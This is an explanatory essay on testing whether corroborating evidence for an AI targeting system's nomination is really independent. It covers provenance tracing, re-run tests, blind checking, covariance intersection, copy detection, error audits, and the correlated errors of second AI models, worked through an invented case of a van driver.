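| What staff remove | Driver's score (threshold 80) |
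|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 |
| The informant's original report | 87 |
| His report and the tags that rest on it | 46 |
| His report, the tags and the people he named in the training data, followed by retraining | 31 |

Removing the report alone does not change the score because the report was never an input to the model. The score falls sharply only when the tags are removed too. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use a source, although a fall is good evidence that it did. If two entries record the same fact, removing only one may have no effect because the other remains. Staff need provenance records to find all the copies.

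Retraining is harder to interpret, since a model's scores can shift whenever its training data changes. Engineers should first retrain the model several times, each time removing as many randomly chosen people as the informant accused. If those random removals move the driver's score by up to 5 points, a fall of 15 points after removing the informant's accusations is evidence that the score depends on them, while a fall of 3 is within the normal variation. Retraining takes too long to do for every nomination, but an army could do it for each informant who supplied many of the training labels.

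The test can also let an officer treat a source as separate evidence when the model has already used it. In the earlier example of the intercepted call, the software put the chance that the driver was a fighter at 75 per cent with the call and 33 per cent without it. The officer can start from 33 per cent and add the call once, which brings the estimate back to 75 per cent.

Evidence collected after the nomination always passes a re-run test, even if the army collected it in response to the score, because the model could not have used it. To run the test, the army also needs a stored copy of the model and its data, and the supplier's permission to experiment on them.

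### Keeping a discipline in reserve

An army can avoid some of these problems by withholding all evidence from one intelligence discipline from the model. If it withholds human intelligence, for example, it can still use its informants to check nominations. It has to keep that evidence out of tags and training labels as well as the entries that produce each score, so it would need another way to teach the model to recognize members, such as captured membership lists.

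Withholding human intelligence from the model, so that informants can check it independently, makes the model weaker. Suppose a model that uses every discipline nominates 950 fighters and 50 civilians, while one without human intelligence nominates the 900 fighters and 100 civilians of the earlier example. An independent informant check then leaves 720 fighters and 10 civilians. Compared with accepting all the full model's nominations, the army approves 40 fewer civilians and 230 fewer fighters, or almost six fewer fighters for each civilian spared. The result is worse if the informants share the model's errors. At a shared-error fraction of 0.5, they would confirm 55 civilians, more than the 50 the full model nominated.

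A less demanding version reserves only some of the informants for checking, perhaps a fifth. Staff should choose them at random, or handlers may assign their best informants to the model and leave the weakest for checking. Relatives and neighbours should stay in the same group, since they hear the same rumours.

Informants in the reserve can lose their independence later. If one of them confirms that a man is a member and staff add him to the next training set, the next model will have learned from that informant too. The army must keep these confirmations out of the training data or remove the informant from the reserve.

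### Checking evidence without seeing the nomination

An analyst who knows that software has flagged a man may see the evidence differently. Itiel Dror, a cognitive researcher at University College London, helped to show this with fingerprint examiners. In an early study, examiners changed 17 per cent of their own previous judgements of the same prints after being led to think that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes that study and another that is closer to machine nomination. In the second study, researchers shuffled computer-ranked lists of possible matches for unknown fingerprints before showing them to examiners. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one.

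In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson, Meissner and several colleagues proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene, documents it and states how confident he is before seeing the suspect's sample. He may revise his notes afterwards, but only within limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, allow additions but no deletions, or require another examiner to review any change to a confident judgement. Dror and colleagues wanted such limits because documenting a change makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards this order of work partly because investigators had found circular reasoning in its wrongful identification of a man named Mayfield.

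For the drone video of the driver, an army could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. A coordinator removes the driver's name, his score and the warehouse tag from the video.
2. The coordinator mixes it with clips of other van drivers whom nobody suspects.
3. An analyst who does not know which clip matters writes down what each man does, how sure he is and what else could explain it.
4. The coordinator reveals the nomination. The analyst may add to his notes but not delete anything.
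5. The officer receives both versions.

The ordinary clips matter because an analyst who receives only one video will guess that its subject is a suspect. Stewart and Kukucka mention a similar proposal to put the faces of people known to be innocent among the candidates that facial recognition returns.

Their own experiment is a good reason for the coordinator to hide the "arms store" tag as well as the 87. It asked 149 adults to compare a criminal's photograph with three faces that a program had supposedly found, all presumably of innocent people. In one task, each face had a randomly assigned confidence score. People rated the face marked 98 as more similar than those marked 90 or 84, but they picked all three as the culprit about equally often. In the other task, each face had a randomly assigned biography. Among people who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man with similar past convictions,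 26 per cent the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23 per cent the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The participants were amateurs, and the two tasks used faces of different races, so the experiment can't show that descriptive details always mislead people more than a number does.

The informant should not know about the nomination either. According to *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, eyewitnesses often changed whom they identified after hearing that the suspect had confessed, and witnesses who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support. An officer who asks "Is the driver a fighter?" reveals what the army suspects. He would learn more by asking the informant to describe everyone who visits the warehouse.

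Irrelevant information that leads examiners to accept weaker matches can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person, according to modelling by Bill Thompson described in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*. Thompson was replying to some forensic scientists who argue that context makes examiners more accurate. Some context is relevant, though. An analyst who does not know that the town's bakeries get their flour in unmarked sacks may misread an ordinary delivery. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) proposes controlling the order in which analysts receive information. The analyst starts with the evidence itself and then receives other relevant material, beginning with the least biasing and most objective (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*). The coordinator could therefore describe the flour trade before the analyst watches the video and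 withhold the score until afterwards.

Blind checking protects the interpretation of evidence from bias, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading, as when a van driver really does resemble a courier. It also requires two people, and a rushed unit might have only one.

### Combining estimates when nobody knows the overlap

Tracing can't always settle whether two estimates share data. Engineers who combine position estimates from several robots often have this problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that treating such estimates as independent produces overconfident results, and describes a cautious alternative called covariance intersection.

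Suppose a phone and a camera each estimate how far along a street the driver is. Their estimates are x₁ and x₂, and their variances, which measure the expected squared error, are P₁ and P₂. Covariance intersection combines them with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂].

If both variances are 100 square metres, each estimate has a typical error of 10 metres. The usual formula for independent estimates adds the two precisions, 1/100 + 1/100, so the combined variance falls to 50 and the typical error to about 7 metres. With covariance intersection, the weights add up to 1, so 1/P = 1/100 whatever ω is, and the variance stays at 100.

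If the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of 50(1 + ρ). At a correlation of 0.8 the variance is 90, so an officer who assumed independence and reported 50 would be far too sure of the location. Covariance intersection never overstates the precision of the combined estimate, whatever the correlation, as long as the variances given for the original estimates are not too small, according to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023).

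This cautious approach can't take advantage of independence that really exists, so *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic. When there is only one number to estimate, the result is never more precise than the better of the two inputs, but in two dimensions there can be a gain. If the phone has a variance of 100 east to west and 400 north to south, and the camera has the reverse, equal weights give 160 in each direction. That is better overall than either estimate alone, but if the estimates were known to be independent, the combined variance would be 80 in each direction. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) treats the difference as a reason to measure the correlation where possible.

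The guarantee applies to estimates such as location, but not to the question of whether a man is a fighter. In the earlier example, three indicators each favoured membership by 3 to 1, but together they favoured it by only 1.35 to 1 when an occupation linked them. An officer who cautiously counted only one of the three would still have overstated the case against a man who showed them all.

### Spotting copies by their shared mistakes

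Shared mistakes may reveal that one database was copied from another when the records don't show it. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two accurate databases will agree on most addresses because the addresses are correct. If both list the same wrong street for a clinic, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third.

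In one illustration, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, with a few errors, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers.

To turn this into a probability, they count the entries on which two sources share a correct value (t), share a false value (f) or disagree (d). In the simplest version of their model,

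odds of copying = α/(1 − α) × [(1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε)]ᵗ × [(cn + ε − cε)/ε]ᶠ × (1 − c)ᵈ.

Here α is the probability of copying before anyone looks at the data, ε is the error rate of an independent source, c is the share of entries that a copier copies, and n is the number of possible false values for each entry. With the values from one test (α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100), each shared correct value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each disagreement divides them by 5, and each shared false value multiplies them by about 400.

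Suppose two lists include the same twelve buildings. Their entries agree correctly on ten and disagree on two, which gives a 6 per cent chance of copying. If both lists instead give the same wrong information for one of those ten, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

Calculating who copied requires knowing which values are true, and vice versa, so the program starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two. Dong and colleagues tested it on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computing books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A majority vote was right for 71 per cent of those 100, the simplest version of copy detection for 83 per cent and the best version for 89 per cent. An older method that allowed for copying only crudely also reached 83 per cent, so not all of the improvement required their analysis.

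The method suits lists of buildings, phone directories and other databases with many entries. It works badly on a label such as "fighter", which has only one possible wrong value. With n = 1, which is outside the model's assumptions, a shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by only about 4. Some mistakes, such as an out-of-date address, are common even without copying, and extended versions of the model give them less weight. Databases that share such a mistake are still poor checks on one another. Dong and colleagues define dependence as taking data from a common source, which is narrower than having errors that tend to coincide.

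### Measuring shared errors in past cases

An army can measure shared errors without knowing what caused them. Auditors would assemble a group of civilians whom the software wrongly nominated and a second group drawn from civilians in general. They would ask the second source about both, without revealing which group each person came from. If it wrongly confirms a share s of the first group and a share q of the second, the shared-error fraction is approximately

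b = (s − q) / (1 − q).

If an informant wrongly confirms 55 of 100 nominated civilians and 10 per cent of other civilians, b is 0.5. If q is known accurately, the uncertainty from chance alone is a range of about 0.4 to 0.6. With only 20 nominated civilians, 11 wrong confirmations give the same estimate but a range of roughly 0.25 to 0.75, which is too wide to be much use to a commander. Auditors would need still more cases to produce separate figures for drivers and shopkeepers.

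They also need to know who was a civilian, which can be very difficult to establish after a strike. Relatives may have reasons to deny that a man belonged to an armed group, and the group may have reasons to claim him. The unit that carried out the strike has an interest in the strike being judged correct. Outsiders may be left with two incompatible accounts of who died, as happened in Takhar.

Auditors would bias the estimate of b if they used the second source to settle doubtful cases. Suppose they take the informant's word for 30 of the 55 civilians he wrongly confirmed and record them as fighters. The sample then contains 70 civilians, of whom he confirmed 25. The estimate of b falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, which makes the informant look more independent than he is.

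Better evidence may come from people the software nominated but the army did not attack. Some are later detained or found on a captured membership list, while others continue in civilian work for years. They are not typical of all nominees, because the evidence against those the army rejected was probably weaker. An audit should therefore include a random sample of all nominations, reviewed by investigators who have not seen the score or the second source's answer.

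### A second AI model as the second source

Checking a target with a second model is quick and doesn't require meeting an informant, but if the model uses the same phone records and photographs, it adds no new source. It might still catch some of the first model's errors, though the evidence from language models is discouraging.

Kim and colleagues also examined answers from 349 models to another set of test questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

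Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers, which is close to what a checking model would do. Each judging model overrated less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself. It often overrated models from its own supplier even more.

Errors in different models' forecasts are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If each model's errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2 it would be reduced by 53 per cent, and with full independence by 67 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones are not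 obviously a better choice, because more accurate models tend to share more errors.

An army could test whether two of its targeting models are independent by checking whether the second also nominates civilians whom the first wrongly nominated. The second model is more plausibly independent if it analyses something new, such as recordings the first never received. In that case the recordings are the second source, and the model is a tool for reading them.

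### The driver's folder under every test

Suppose an analyst proposes the drone video as the second source for the driver. The video shows him carrying sacks, and its caption reads "moving supplies". The results below are invented but consistent with the facts of the case given earlier.

| Method | What staff find | What it means for the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing | The score sent the drone, and the caption relies on the informant's "arms store" tag | The caption and the score share an origin |
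| Re-run test | The score stays at 87 without the video but falls to 46 without the tags | The nomination depends heavily on the informant |
| Reserved discipline | One informant whom the army kept out of the model is a baker | An unused source may be available |
| Blind checking | An analyst who sees the clip among others writes "unloads sacks, contents unknown" | The video does not support membership |
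| Covariance intersection | The phone and the camera agree on his position, and staff claim no extra precision | This concerns location only |
| Copy detection | The signals and imagery units' building lists share one mistake in twelve entries | One unit probably copied the other's list |
| Past cases | Analysts who knew the score had wrongly confirmed 11 of 20 drivers | Their captions are weak evidence about drivers |
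| Second AI model | It scores him 91 on the same data | It adds no source |

The officer began with phone records, photographs and a video that seemed to support one another. Now the case for the driver's membership rests mainly on one informant. Staff ask the baker to describe the people who deliver to his shop, without revealing whom they suspect. He says that the driver has brought flour every week for years. This doesn't rule out that the driver is a fighter, but it explains the calls, the parked van and the sacks without supporting the accusation. The officer rejects the target because the folder has no second source.

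Tracing and the blind check alone would have stopped this folder, and staff could do both for a single target. The army would run retraining, copy detection and audits periodically on the whole system. An officer could then use the results to know in advance which combinations of sources he may count as two independent sources.

### Secrecy, exhausted sources and deception

Agencies sometimes hide their informants' identities from one another, so two services may unknowingly pay the same man, and a reviewer who sees only their reports can't tell. A trusted office could compare the identities and disclose only whether they match. This check would not reveal whether two different informants had heard the same story from a shared acquaintance. A foreign service may also refuse any comparison, much as the service that handled Curveball refused the Americans direct access to him. In that case,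 the cautious course is to count its report and the army's own as one source.

The tests can also show that no independent source is left. If a fusion system has already used every informant's report, intercept and photograph, nothing on file can independently corroborate its nomination. The army then has to make a new observation, and the nomination will influence where it looks. If the army has no reserved informants in the district and can't send a patrol, it may have to wait or give up the target.

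Deception can pass every test of independence. An enemy who wants the army to kill a rival could hide a fighter's phone in the rival's van, have known fighters meet him in view of a drone, and send an informant to accuse him. Separate collectors would have gathered the evidence, the model would not have used the informant's accusation, and an analyst who was not told of the nomination would accurately describe a meeting with fighters.

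Dong and colleagues ran a similar simulation, adding lying sources to a set of 25, of which only five were independent. Liars who copied everything from one another were easy to detect, and even 1,000 of them could not get one false value accepted. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other entries and filled in the rest at random. Four were enough when one was accurate on everything except the lie and the others copied 80 per cent of their remaining entries from it. Getting five false values accepted this way took more than 700 liars.

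It is much easier for an enemy to frame one man than to corrupt a whole database. Evidence that the enemy did not know the army could obtain, such as an old payroll or a witness whom staff chose at random, protects better against this than another report of the kind the enemy expects the army to collect.
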